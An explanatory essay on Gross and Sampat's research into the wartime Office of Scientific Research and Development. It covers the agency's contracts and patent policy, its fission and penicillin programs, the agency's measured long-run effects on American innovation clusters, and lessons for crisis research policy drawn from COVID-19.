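# Gross and Sampat on America's wartime research agency, and its use as a model for AI programs

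## How the United States organized wartime research, 1940 to 1945

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) funded and directed civilian research for the United States government during the Second World War. Its contractors worked on radar, rockets, penicillin, antimalarial drugs and, until the Army took over the work in 1943, the atomic bomb. The economists Daniel Gross of Duke University and Bhaven Sampat of Johns Hopkins University have spent several years studying how the agency ran, how its spending affected American invention afterwards, and whether its methods suit later emergencies. The answers matter to people who plan government AI programs, because they often describe those programs as new Manhattan Projects, after the Army program that built the bomb. Fission was one of dozens of OSRD programs, and *Crisis Innovation* (2022), Gross and Sampat's short summary of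 their research, calls the agency's work as a whole "many moonshots pursued all at once".

### From a one-page proposal to an agency

Before 1940 the federal government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture, as Gross and Sampat recount in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022), their main study of how OSRD worked. The National Institute of Health, which had existed since 1930, had a small budget and spent most of it in house. Plans for something larger had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers needed some accounting for their money. Military research was weak too, even though Congress had granted every dollar the armed services requested for research and development in the decade before the war, according to a history of the period by NIST, the federal standards institute.

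The fall of France in 1940 persuaded a small group of science administrators to act. Their leader was Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington. He had the support of Karl Compton, the president of MIT, James Conant, the president of Harvard, and Frank Jewett, who headed both Bell Labs and the National Academy of Sciences. On June 12 Bush took a one-page proposal to President Roosevelt, and by June 27 the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) had been formally established, with Bush as chair and money from the president's discretionary budget. It had eight members and no other staff. At its first meeting, on July 2, the committee decided to contract research out to universities and companies and to run no laboratories of its own, a radical step at the time. Gross and Sampat attribute the decision to the approach of war, which they say forced a settlement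 of the old argument about autonomy and accountability.

NDRC placed over 200 contracts in its first year. It could fund research but was poorly placed to carry a device through engineering and development, and its links with the military's own researchers were weak. It also had no medical program, although disease had killed more servicemen than wounds had in nearly every earlier American war. Roosevelt signed Executive Order 8807 on June 28, 1941, creating OSRD to fill these gaps. Bush became its director, Congress now supplied the money, and NDRC became the branch for weapons and devices. A new Committee on Medical Research (CMR) took on the medical work. Bush had not wanted this work because, as he later wrote in his autobiography, he thought doctors unusually prone to feuding. He accepted it once he was sure that Roosevelt would back him in quarrels with other agencies.

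Spending rose from $6.2 million in fiscal year 1940–41 to $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43. By the middle of 1946 the total had passed $536 million, or over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat count over 2,500 contracts. At its peak the agency had about 1,500 personnel, 850 of them full-time paid employees, while tens of thousands of scientists worked for its contractors. MIT alone received 23 percent of the money and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) almost 17 percent. The ten largest industrial contractors together received less than Caltech. CMR's budget was at most about a tenth of NDRC's.

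### How the agency worked

Gross and Sampat sort OSRD's practice into six functions: organizational design, setting priorities, selecting researchers, incentives, coordination, and getting results into use.

Civilian scientists ran the organization at every level, and many of them had never done or managed applied research. Bush had direct access to Roosevelt and used it sparingly. The division chiefs below him ran their own fields with considerable independence. NDRC had eighteen main divisions after a reorganization in December 1942, and its structure kept changing as new problems came up. Gross and Sampat think the agency's newness helped. There was almost no precedent for such work, so there was little red tape, and OSRD invented its rules as it went. It also had an effectively unlimited budget.

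An NDRC project could begin with one of the agency's own sections, the Army or Navy, or an Allied government. The section drew up a plan that named possible contractors and estimated the cost and duration. The committee voted at its weekly meeting and Bush made the final decision, though he could also authorize urgent work immediately. CMR mostly waited for laboratories to submit proposals, and committees of the National Research Council then gave them letter grades. Peer review on that scale was new to medicine. Bush required first that any project help win the war, and he ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rocketry because he thought the bomb was more likely to be ready in time. Fundamental research mostly had to wait. Conant thought it should be done before a crisis, but OSRD did fund it in fission, where the potential benefit was very large.

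To find contractors, NDRC surveyed universities in the summer of 1940 about their facilities, staff and current research. People at the agency nicknamed the resulting list "the Bible" and used it throughout the war. Divisions preferred institutions that could start with the fewest new people and the least new equipment. NDRC put speed and quality ahead of saving money or spreading it around the country. Its leaders chose this approach even though they expected criticism for it.

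OSRD put far more of its effort into coordination than most research funders did then or do now. Military liaison officers followed individual projects from day to day and helped arrange field tests. An Advisory Council brought the heads of the research agencies together with the Army and Navy. Exchange with Britain began in the fall of 1940, when a mission under Sir Henry Tizard brought over the cavity magnetron, the component that made the American microwave radar program possible. OSRD later kept an office in London, and the British kept one in Washington. However, security rules limited the information shared between NDRC's own divisions to what the work required.

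OSRD also helped get its inventions manufactured and used in the field. One office found manufacturers for trial batches, which could be one radar set or several thousand rockets. Soldiers who tested new devices without expert help often misused them or drew the wrong conclusions, so the agency began to send scientists into the field. The Radiation Laboratory at MIT, the center of radar research, grew to nearly 4,000 people. Its staff at first expected to hand a rough working model to a manufacturer and move on, but this didn't work. Companies ended up sending engineers to the laboratory to learn each device before they set up production, and in the last years of the war the laboratory's researchers stayed with a project through manufacturing design.

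### The research contract and the patent clauses

OSRD had to invent a legal instrument, the research contract, to give contractors incentives. The contractor agreed to investigate a given problem and deliver a final report by a specified date. The contract described the objective in general terms and left the method to the researchers. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work was going well. The government was buying research and could not insist on a finished device, which is why one historian cited by Gross and Sampat called the arrangement "part contract and part grant". The short term probably mattered as much as the loose wording, since it gave OSRD a regular chance to end work that was not going well.

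A proposal could pass review within a week, and OSRD then sent the contractor a letter of intent. Contractors almost always started work on the basis of that letter, weeks or months before signing a contract. Research at the Radiation Laboratory, for example, began on November 10, 1940, several months before MIT and the government had a final agreement.

OSRD also paid overhead, which was new. Under its rule of "no profit, no loss," a contractor should recover its full costs and earn nothing more. According to *Indirect Cost Recovery and American Innovation*, a 2025 IFP policy brief by Gross, Sampat and the economist Pierre Azoulay, universities received an extra 50 percent of the salaries on a contract, while companies received 100 percent because they were expected to pay taxes. The flat rates were quick to apply, but officials knew at the time that they overpaid some institutions and underpaid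 others.

Patents caused more trouble. NDRC's first contracts gave the agency sole power to decide whether to patent an invention and who would own the rights, on the principle that the public should own what it had paid for. Several companies refused to sign. NDRC was asking them to lend their best people, at cost, for work that was often close to their own business. Under this clause, a company might lose the use of its own staff's inventions, and the government might then license them to a competitor.

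After long negotiations, NDRC drafted a second clause, called the "long form" because of its length. It gave the contractor the first right to patent. The government received an irrevocable, royalty-free license for military, naval and national defense purposes. NDRC had wanted a license for all government uses but didn't get it. If the contractor chose not to file for a patent, the government could file, and the contractor kept a free, nonexclusive license.

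OSRD kept the original clause as the "short form" and used it for medical research and for the big university laboratories, where the government had supplied much of the equipment and staff. The clause was less harsh in practice than on paper, because the officer in charge could still leave rights with a contractor when an invention grew out of the company's own know-how, according to the official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the Army organization that ran the bomb project. Even so, many companies in the malaria program never signed formal contracts, possibly because of the short form.

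Fission contracts began under the long form. In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt directed the government to control the project through patents as far as possible, since whoever holds title to an invention decides who may use it. Officials then renegotiated the early contracts to the short form and, according to the Manhattan District, made the change retroactive to each contract's effective date.

### Fission: five methods at once

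The NDRC inherited a small government committee on uranium in June 1940, and its leaders disagreed about whether fission had any military use. They consulted a panel of physicists from outside the program, who recommended a much stronger effort but conceded that useful results would probably take years. Spending stayed at a few hundred thousand dollars. In October 1941 Bush gave Roosevelt a cautious account of the prospects, and Roosevelt told him to proceed. The program expanded quickly after Pearl Harbor.

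The hard part of building an atomic bomb was obtaining the material. A bomb needed either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is extremely difficult to separate from the common one, or plutonium, which physicists had to make from uranium in a reactor. Nobody knew which production method would work on an industrial scale, so by May 1942 OSRD was backing five: centrifuges, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation for uranium-235, and graphite and heavy-water reactors for plutonium. The scientists in charge proposed to start building pilot plants for all five before any method had been shown to work, because Germany was probably working on a bomb too and they judged that even a brief delay could be catastrophic.

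The group at the University of Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction on December 2, 1942. At the rate of that first reactor, making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken 70,000 years. The program had dropped the centrifuge by the spring of 1943, and dropped heavy water soon afterwards.

OSRD transferred the fission work to the Army on May 1, 1943. Brigadier General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, turned the research groups into an engineering and production effort and recruited industrial companies to run the production sites. Bush and Conant stayed on as advisers. Gross and Sampat value OSRD's fission contracts at $19 million in one place and $14.4 million in another, roughly 3 percent of the agency's wartime spending in either case. The Manhattan Project, as people usually remember it, was the later part of this effort. Before the transfer, OSRD had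 paid for the physics and for most of the work to determine which methods to keep.

### Penicillin: two routes, one of which worked

Alexander Fleming had reported penicillin's effect on bacteria in 1929, and a team at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernest Chain purified it a decade later. They could not make enough in wartime Britain for human trials, so Florey came to the United States for help in 1941. A. N. Richards, chairman of the Committee on Medical Research (CMR), promised to do everything possible. CMR then backed efforts both to grow the mold in quantity and extract the drug, and to work out the molecule's structure and synthesize it. Many chemists expected to manage the synthesis within months.

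For the natural route, CMR acted mostly as a broker. The molecule was already known, so companies could expect little patent protection beyond the manufacturing process, and the first firms CMR approached, Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle, were reluctant. CMR showed them evidence that the drug worked, passed information among them, and negotiated antitrust waivers so that they could cooperate. The firms paid for their own early production work, while CMR took charge of clinical testing, which eventually produced reports on over 10,000 patients. Another agency, the War Production Board, later recruited 20 companies for large-scale plants, and the government gave some help with construction.

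Monthly penicillin output reached 117.5 billion units in June 1944 and nearly 650 billion in June 1945, enough to treat about 650,000 people a month at about a million units each. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to under $1. The synthetic program never produced a usable process, and CMR closed it once the natural route had succeeded. Its chemistry later helped researchers develop the semi-synthetic penicillins of the 1950s.

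The failed effort to synthesize penicillin may also have done some harm. A company that built a fermentation plant risked seeing it become worthless if the chemists succeeded, and Gross and Sampat cite the historian Peter Neushul's allegation that this fear slowed investment. The evidence is thin, but the mechanism is plausible. The government needed companies to risk their own capital on fermentation while it paid for research into synthesis. The same problem would not have arisen in fission, where the government paid for the plants and was the only customer, so a rival method added to its costs without deterring investors.

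### Failures, and who recorded them

OSRD had ordinary bureaucratic problems. The Naval Research Laboratory saw NDRC as a competitor, so Bush lobbied other Navy offices instead. Divisions fought over projects that crossed their boundaries, such as the use of radar to aim guns. One dispute ended in a joint venture, and Bush settled another by decree. Military liaison officers changed posts so often that it hurt working relationships, a problem OSRD eased but never solved. In the search for a malaria drug, CMR supported animal tests of over 14,000 compounds, but the best drug it produced, chloroquine, came too late for the war. Troops took atabrine, which was on sale before the war, after further research showed that it was safe and effective. Some of CMR's trials used prisoners and people in institutions, which today's research rules would forbid.

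Much of this history comes from insiders. Irvin Stewart, OSRD's executive secretary, is Gross and Sampat's source for how the contracts and letters of intent worked. James Phinney Baxter, its official historian, is their source for the five fission methods and the penicillin output. Gross and Sampat warn that such authors may have had policy agendas and that their accounts should be read cautiously. Bush certainly had an agenda, since near the end of the war he helped arrange for Roosevelt to ask him publicly what lessons the wartime experience held for peacetime science, in order to head off a rival plan from Senator Harley Kilgore. The contract figures are more reliable, because Gross and Sampat compiled them from the agency's records in the National Archives. The evidence that OSRD had little red tape and gave researchers a free hand comes largely from the people who ran it.

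## What the wartime spending did to American invention by 1970

OSRD's research contracts ended or passed to other agencies soon after the war, but many of the places where it had paid for the most invention kept growing as centers of technology for decades. Gross and Sampat conclude that the wartime money caused lasting growth, though only in places that were already inventive. *Inventing the Endless Frontier* (2020) presented their first estimates. They later renamed the paper *America, Jump-started* and published it in the *American Economic Review* in December 2023. The September 2022 working paper sets out the estimates in most detail. A July 2023 revision has the same headline figure, according to *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023), a short summary by the think tank ITIF.

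### The data

OSRD recorded its contracts and inventions on index cards. From these and related records, Gross and Sampat identified 2,254 research contracts with 461 contractors, excluding cancelled and purely administrative ones. (Their study of how the agency worked gives a higher figure, over 2,500.) The contractors reported 7,910 inventions. Gross and Sampat traced 3,137 patents to OSRD funding, several hundred of them using a list of Manhattan Project patents that another researcher had obtained through a public records request. The files they released with the article, *Data and Code for: America, Jump-started* (2023), combine about 20 sources.

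Gross and Sampat then placed these patents among all US patents granted from 1920 to 1979. The inventors' locations were hard to determine because, before 1976, addresses appear only in the text of the patent. Three existing datasets extract them, but any two agree only about 80 percent of the time. They kept a patent only if at least two of the three datasets gave the same location.

Gross and Sampat study clusters, each of which is one technology area in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT are. They measure a cluster's exposure to the war effort by its OSRD rate, the share of its patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD funded. The rate was 45.5 percent for communications in Middlesex and 68.3 percent for nuclear technology in Alameda County, California, which includes Berkeley. Rates this high were rare. In Cook County, Illinois,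 which includes Chicago, OSRD funded 0.7 percent of patents across all technologies. Gross and Sampat used patents rather than contract dollars because patents are a result of research and show more closely where people did the work.

### The comparison

For each year from 1931 to 1970, Gross and Sampat estimate whether clusters with a higher OSRD rate had gained on clusters with a lower one since 1930. In symbols:

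ln(Patents_ict) = β_t × ln(OSRD rate_ic) + α_ic + δ_t + ε_ict

Here i is the county, c the technology area and t the year. The constant α_ic captures whatever was permanently different about each cluster, δ_t captures whatever happened to patenting everywhere in a given year, and ε_ict is the unexplained remainder. The main coefficient, β_t, measures how much more a heavily funded cluster had grown by year t. Because zero has no logarithm, this version leaves out clusters with no OSRD patents. Gross and Sampat also run a second version that sorts the funded clusters into four groups by OSRD rate and compares each group with clusters that received nothing.

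OSRD gave contracts to people who could deliver quickly, so the places it funded were more inventive to begin with. The constant α_ic accounts for that head start, but not for a difference in growth. If Middlesex had already been pulling away from other counties in the 1930s, it would probably have been further ahead in 1970 with or without a war. The estimates for the 1930s matter because they show no statistical difference in growth between clusters that OSRD would later fund heavily and those it would fund lightly. In *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), an American Economic Association interview with Gross and Sampat, Gross also said that the favored places started at a higher level but were not on a different trend.

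The history also offers some support. OSRD chose projects for their usefulness in the war, regardless of their commercial prospects. Boston was not an electronics hub when the radar laboratory went to MIT. The university had a few microwave scientists, close ties to Bush and Compton, and a location near an airport and the ocean.

This evidence makes a good case, but parallel growth in the 1930s cannot rule out a postwar change that would have favored the same places anyway. For example, electronics might have boomed in the 1950s around the strongest physics departments even without OSRD.

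### How large the effect was

Middlesex County shows the pattern most clearly. Its patenting was steady before the war, roughly doubled near the war's end, and then fell back to about the old level. It began to climb in the early 1950s, and by the mid-1960s the county was filing twice as many patents as before the war, while other Massachusetts counties changed little. The swings were far larger in communications, where patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, dropped back, and by 1965 stood at more than ten times their prewar level.

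Clusters with higher OSRD rates followed a similar path across the country. In the 2022 working paper, a doubling of the OSRD rate is associated with 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. The pattern holds when Gross and Sampat weight patents by later citations, count patents per resident, and drop California, Massachusetts, New Jersey or New York.

Gross and Sampat's equation has logarithms on both sides, so doubling the OSRD rate multiplies patents by 2 to the power β, and a 30 percent gain requires a β of 0.38. The coefficients in the paper's tables are smaller. For patents without government funding, β is 0.221 in 1965–70, which implies a gain of 17 percent. That estimate covers a narrower set of patents and averages several years, so it need not match the headline figure exactly. But Gross and Sampat also seem to read coefficients directly as percentages. They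 describe coefficients of about 0.16 to 0.25 for new companies as gains of 15 to 25 percent, but the exact conversion gives 12 to 19 percent. If they did the same with the headline result, β in 1970 was about 0.3 and doubling the OSRD rate raised patents by 23 percent.

Suppose two clusters each filed 100 patents a year before the war. OSRD funded 5 percent of the wartime patents in one and 10 percent in the other, and by 1970 the first had grown to 150 patents a year. The second would then be filing 195 a year by the paper's stated figure, about 185 with a β of 0.3, or about 175 with the coefficient from the table. The difference is much larger for places like Middlesex. A cluster where OSRD funded 40 percent of wartime patents is three doublings above one where it funded 5 percent, and at a β of 0.3 it would be filing 87 percent more patents.

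Gross and Sampat also report that by 1970 the heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. Elsewhere in the same working paper, they put the gain for the top quarter at 60 percent. Both figures may come from one estimate, since a log coefficient of 0.47 can be read directly as about 47 percent or converted to a 60 percent increase.

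### Jobs and new companies

Gross and Sampat also looked for effects beyond patents in the electrical and electronic industries, where OSRD had been most active. In 1980, they found, these industries employed many more people in counties that had produced related OSRD patents. They also state that doubling the OSRD rate is associated with more than twice the employment in 1980 and more than twice as many new companies by the 1970s. ITIF repeats both claims from the paper's 2023 revision.

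The employment estimates are the weakest numbers in the study. The employment data have no prewar years, so nobody can check whether the counties were on parallel trends before the war, and the company records include only firms that survived to 1980. The "doubling" of employment is also doubtful. To keep counties with zeros in the sample, Gross and Sampat replaced the logarithm with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but is almost a straight line for numbers well below one. The working paper defines the OSRD rate as a fraction. If they entered it that way, a rise in the rate from 10 to 20 percent goes with about 11 percent more employment, far short of double. The 2020 version measured the war effort by the number of OSRD patents and found that twice as many patents went with 60 to 65 percent more employment in the 1970s. Counties with more OSRD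 invention probably ended up with more electronics jobs, but the size of the effect is not well established.

### Why the growth lasted

The estimated effect of the wartime spending grew from 1950 to 1970, even though one would expect the effect of a program that ended in the 1940s to fade. Much of the paper is an attempt to explain this growth.

The growth in patenting came entirely from patents that don't cite OSRD patents, which suggests that inventors weren't simply building on OSRD's inventions. This test is fairly weak, because an engineer can use what he learned about radar circuits without citing anyone's patent. Gross and Sampat therefore also looked at who was patenting, and found that most of the growth came from companies and institutions that had never produced an OSRD patent. They also traced former staff of the MIT radar laboratory and a sister laboratory at Harvard, and those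 people didn't account for the growth either.

Cold War spending is a more serious alternative explanation for the growth in patenting. After the war, the government kept funding radar, missiles and nuclear weapons, often in the places where OSRD had funded them. To measure this later funding, Gross and Sampat had another 127,852 Patent Office index cards transcribed, recording the government's rights in patents. For most of the period, the cards more than double the number of patents known to be federally funded. Federally funded patenting did grow in OSRD's old clusters, and defense research accounted for all of that growth. But patenting without federal money grew about as fast. The effect of the wartime funding was also similar in clusters with a lot of federally funded patenting after the war and those with little.

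That is strong evidence that later research grants don't explain everything, but it is less decisive about military spending as a whole. The cards record research that the government paid for or had rights in, so they would miss research that a company funded itself in the hope of winning a military order. Some of the apparently private growth could have depended on the Pentagon as a customer.

Gross and Sampat favor agglomeration as the explanation, meaning that firms, workers and inventors gather in one place because each benefits from being near the others. Consistent with this, local companies already working in a heavily funded field patented more, and local companies from other fields moved into it. Companies elsewhere shifted research in that field to the funded counties, and firms that had never patented before began to do so there. By the late 1960s, inventors in heavily funded clusters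 were citing their neighbors more often. The largest patent holder in each cluster also had a smaller share of the cluster's patents, as a much wider range of firms did research in former company towns.

Economists usually attribute agglomeration to shared facilities, better matches between workers and employers, and learning from people nearby. Gross and Sampat could not separate these causes. They also lacked reliable records of inventors changing employers, which would have been the most direct evidence. Their case for agglomeration therefore rests partly on the failure of the other explanations, and the published *America, Jump-Started* says only, in its abstract, that the effects "appear to be driven by" it.

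### Growth or relocation

When Gross and Sampat split counties by their patenting in the 1930s, the entire effect came from the top 5 percent. OSRD funding had no comparable effect on later patenting in the other 95 percent. *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), a summary of the first version by NBER, which issued the working paper, says that the war effort "did not create these technology clusters per se". It made existing centers grow faster. The effect was strongest in electrical and electronic technology, where Gross and Sampat estimated a long-run gain of 40 percent, but electronics is also the field most likely to have grown quickly without OSRD.

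A harder problem is that the local estimates measure gaps between places, so they can count research that moved as growth. If a company moves a laboratory that files ten patents a year from a lightly funded county to a heavily funded one, the gap between the two counties widens by twenty patents a year, but the country gains none. Patenting did fall after the war in the clusters with the least OSRD funding, and some of the growth elsewhere came from companies that had moved research in from other counties. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the local growth, in patents or in jobs, was new.

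Gross and Sampat also compared patents granted in the United States with those granted in Britain and France, before and after the war, technology by technology. Moves between American counties cannot affect this comparison. In the quarter of technologies that OSRD had funded most heavily, American patenting after the war was over 40 percent higher than the foreign record would predict. A worldwide boom in electronics would have raised British and French patenting too, so the comparison also answers part of the worry about electronics. But it measures the gain against technologies that OSRD never funded, so Americans may have invented more in total, or they may have turned to radio and electronics from other things. The result is therefore firm evidence that American invention changed direction, but only weak evidence that the total grew.

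The economic historian Alexander Field argues in *The Economic Consequences of US Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that mobilization hurt American productivity. His view of the period is much less favorable than Gross and Sampat's, but both could be right, because he is writing about the whole war economy, of which OSRD was a very small part. Still, his argument is a reason not to take the growth of electronics clusters as proof that the war was good for the economy, since patent counts in the favored technologies leave out whatever the war displaced.

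Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley's 2022 working paper, *Moonshot*, offers more encouraging evidence from the space race. According to Gross and Sampat's summary, it found that manufacturing employment, output and productivity grew faster in counties targeted for space research, both during the program and after it. This is a second case of an urgent government program with lasting local effects, measured by production instead of patents.

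Patents are an especially poor measure of OSRD's medical research, because its medical researchers mostly published their results. The agency's contracts led to only 27 patents in the drugs category, so the main estimates barely capture penicillin and the malaria program, which were among its best-known work. Gross and Sampat study medicine separately in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (2025), which covers the war and the expansion of biomedicine in the twentieth century.

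### Bush and Kilgore

During the war, Senator Harley Kilgore, a New Deal Democrat from West Virginia, was already objecting that a few universities and big companies were getting most of OSRD's money. MIT, Caltech and Harvard alone received nearly half, and all three had people among OSRD's leaders. Kilgore also disliked the contracts that let companies keep their patents. In 1944 he proposed a National Science Foundation that would pay for basic and applied research on social and economic problems, spread the money around the country, keep the resulting patents public and answer to elected officials.

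Bush responded with *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945). He also wanted a single agency, but one run by scientists that would fund basic research by the best people and institutions. The foundation that Congress created in 1950 was closer to Bush's plan, though its budget was small. By then the National Institutes of Health, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Navy's research office had taken over many of OSRD's remaining contracts.

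Gross and Sampat think their results support Bush's claim that federal research money can lead to innovation and economic growth, although Bush made that claim about basic research and OSRD had paid mostly for applied research. They also write that Kilgore "was right to be concerned" about concentration, since the funding widened the gap between the leading centers and everywhere else. In the American Economic Association interview, Sampat said that large programs tied to particular places can worsen regional inequality even when they promote innovation.

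Nobody knows how the country would have done if OSRD had spread its money more evenly. The finding about the top 5 percent of counties doesn't settle the question, because research money may have lasting effects only where there are already many inventors, or the other counties may never have received enough to show a result. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson have argued that wider funding could be worth some loss of efficiency, because it would give more of the public a reason to support research. That argument is easier to accept in peacetime than in a war. Gross and Sampat (2021) later listed the choice between concentrated and distributed funding among four main tradeoffs in a crisis.

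## What Gross and Sampat drew from the comparison with COVID-19, 2020 to 2023

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists and officials called for a new Manhattan Project, but economists had little theory about how a government should run research in an emergency. In *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (2021, published as a book chapter in 2022), Gross and Sampat compared the wartime and pandemic responses and set out the main choices in running an emergency research program. A shorter companion paper, *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (2021), explains why they think the usual economics of research doesn't fit a crisis very well.

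### Why a crisis needs more than research money

The standard case for public research funding goes back to Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962). In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow treated invention as the production of information and gave three reasons why competitive markets will probably pay for too little of it. First, research is risky, and a company can't insure itself against failure because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. Second, information is hard to own because anyone who buys it can copy it cheaply, and patents stop only some of the copying. If a company discovers that a metal resists heat, for example, other inventors will test related metals without paying the company. Third, a discovery costs the same to make however many people use it. Society gains most when everyone can use it for free, but then nobody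 has a commercial reason to pay for the research.

Gross and Sampat accept this argument and think a crisis strengthens it, because the benefits of a solution are larger and companies are less sure of being paid. They add that spending too little on research is a worse mistake than spending too much, which wastes some money, because the threat may grow until it is much harder to contain.

Nelson and Arrow asked how much research a society should fund in general, but in a crisis the aim is to end a particular threat quickly, mostly by applying existing science. Gross and Sampat argue that this requires work the standard theory often leaves out. Someone has to coordinate the researchers, fund rival approaches to the same problem, and make sure that people can manufacture and use the result. It may even make sense to build a factory before anyone knows whether the product works.

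A made-up example shows why paying for rival approaches can make sense. Suppose each attempt at a vaccine costs $1 billion and has a 30 percent chance of success, independent of the others. If a working vaccine is worth $5 billion, a second attempt adds 21 percentage points to the chance of at least one success, or $1.05 billion in expected value, which just covers its cost. A third adds only about $0.7 billion. If the vaccine is worth $500 billion, fifteen attempts are worth funding. Fifteen vaccines that all used the same technique would be a much poorer investment, because they could all fail for the same reason.

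### The American response to COVID-19

On February 9, 2020, three weeks after the first confirmed American case, the White House adviser Peter Navarro called for a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines. He wanted the government to back several candidates at once and move money toward the best ones as results came in. Operation Warp Speed, which the government announced that spring, largely worked this way. It brought together health agencies, the military and private companies, and aimed to deliver hundreds of millions of doses by the end of the year.

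Most of the money went through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which Congress had created in 2006 to help bring emergency drugs and vaccines through late-stage development. Its authorized spending for 2014 to 2018 was less than $3 billion. By April 2021 its COVID contracts totaled $26.5 billion, about three-quarters of it for vaccines, according to Gross and Sampat.

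Warp Speed looked for vaccines that might enter trials by the end of 2020 and that companies could quickly make in large quantities. It supported eight vaccines across four technical approaches, including messenger RNA, and publicly announced six of the vaccines. It paid for trials and factories in advance and promised to buy doses at a set price if a vaccine succeeded. Pfizer took only the purchase agreement. Some economists had recommended promising to buy from any successful producer, so that officials wouldn't have to pick winners, but Warp Speed made its promises to particular companies.

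The program worked very well. In April 2020, a *New York Times* editorial warned that a COVID-19 vaccine was unlikely to arrive soon, since the fastest vaccine ever developed had taken four years. By the time Gross and Sampat finished their paper in June 2021, Americans were already receiving three different COVID-19 vaccines.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, played a smaller part. By April 2021 it had put $3.9 billion into 2,126 COVID grants. Its normal peer review was too slow, so it gave priority to supplementing existing grants for a year, which needs no review. It also started ACTIV, which coordinated trials of treatments and vaccines, and RADx, which sped up the development of diagnostic tests. The National Science Foundation spent another $278 million, mostly outside medicine.

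These sums were small compared with the rest of the federal response. By March 2021 the government had appropriated $4 trillion for pandemic recovery, and less than 1 percent of that was for research on vaccines and treatments. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion. BARDA's contracts would have paid for themselves by preventing less than 0.2 percent of that loss, which supports Gross and Sampat's view that a government should err on the side of spending too much.

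### How it compared with OSRD

After adjusting for inflation, OSRD's spending over the whole war came to less than a third of BARDA's COVID contracts. The comparison is a little unfair because BARDA also paid for factories and finished doses, while other agencies paid for most wartime production. The bigger differences were in how many problems the government took on and how closely it directed the work.

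OSRD worked on dozens of problems at once, while the federal COVID effort concentrated on vaccines and, to a lesser extent, drugs. Gross and Sampat found that no agency looked for gaps and prevented duplication in COVID research, as CMR, OSRD's medical branch, had done during the war. Researchers ran many trials of hydroxychloroquine, even though trials compete for a limited supply of sick patients. CMR had decided which investigators would get patients and scarce penicillin. During the pandemic, no agency listed urgent questions about masks, school reopenings or lockdowns, assigned them to researchers and summarized the answers.

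Researchers did a great deal of this work anyway. By April 2021 they had written over 130,000 academic articles on COVID, mostly without federal direction. Only a handful of American universities had adequate resources for research in 1940, but hundreds did by 2020. Federal research spending in 2020 was about 50 times what OSRD had spent in its peak year. Decades of public funding had built the capacity that let so many researchers turn to COVID so quickly. Gross and Sampat suggest that the size of the system may also have made it harder to coordinate.

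International cooperation was uneven. Chinese researchers posted the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, which Gross and Sampat compare to the British mission that brought the magnetron to America. But the American vaccine program did not collaborate with China's or Russia's.

Gross and Sampat know much more about the war than about the pandemic. They have OSRD's archives, but Warp Speed was secretive, so for the pandemic they had to rely mostly on published contracts, official statements and news reports. They warn against drawing quick conclusions about why the government relied on BARDA instead of NIH, since politics may have played a part.

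### Four trade-offs

The first choice is whether officials or researchers should set priorities. In the war, NDRC mostly chose its own projects, while CMR invited proposals on broad problems. Warp Speed also seems to have set priorities from the top, while most NIH and National Science Foundation grants began with researchers' own ideas. Gross and Sampat argue that whoever has the most information should decide. In a crisis, that is often a central agency, because it can hear from users and knows about practical limits that a laboratory might miss, such as whether clinics have freezers cold enough for a vaccine. By the same logic, researchers should decide when the hard question is what is scientifically possible, as in most basic research. Both situations arose in the pandemic, since a hospital or school often understood its own problem better than anyone in Washington did.

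The government also has to decide whether to fund a few leading institutions or many. OSRD spent over 90 percent of its money in ten states, and Warp Speed relied on a small number of companies. Gross and Sampat think concentrating the money raises the average quality of the work but may miss the rare, excellent idea from someone unexpected. Kilgore warned during the war that missing such ideas could delay victory.

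Gross and Sampat would spread the money more widely only if three conditions hold: the wider pool of researchers is capable, the work divides into separate parts, and the sponsor can easily tell good results from bad. Radar did not meet the second condition, because every part of a radar set affects the others. The search for malaria drugs did, since many laboratories could each test different compounds. For vaccines, the argument was about how many candidates to back, and several economists thought that Operation Warp Speed should have backed more.

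Patent policy is harder to settle, because patents encourage companies to invent but can also slow the spread of what they invent. OSRD let most industrial contractors keep their patents. It could have met many of the companies' objections to its first contracts with money, but Gross and Sampat argue that owning the results also gives a company a reason to put its best people on the problem.

The same dispute arose again during the pandemic. State attorneys general wanted the government to use its legal powers to widen access to remdesivir, an antiviral drug that NIH had helped develop, according to several legal scholars. The health department gave up any claim to Pfizer's vaccine patents, saying it had not paid for the research and needed doses quickly.

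Public ownership or compulsory licensing makes more sense when the invention already exists and other companies could easily copy it. The COVID vaccines may not have been easy to copy. Moderna and AstraZeneca both promised not to enforce their patents during the pandemic, yet by mid-2021 few other companies had begun making copies. Gross and Sampat think the obstacle may have been a lack of manufacturing know-how, which a patent license doesn't provide, though they also note that copying may need more time to become profitable. They also worry that companies expecting to lose their patents in every crisis will do less research beforehand on things that might be needed. They don't claim to know where the right balance lies.

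The last trade-off is how much other research to interrupt. OSRD tried to limit the damage by using university facilities, sometimes the investigators' own laboratories. The Patent Office was less careful, and Gross and Sampat report that at the height of the war it kept secret more than half of the patents in some sensitive fields, and in some cases 90 percent. Gross's research on the policy found that it kept inventions out of commercial use and held back later work based on them.

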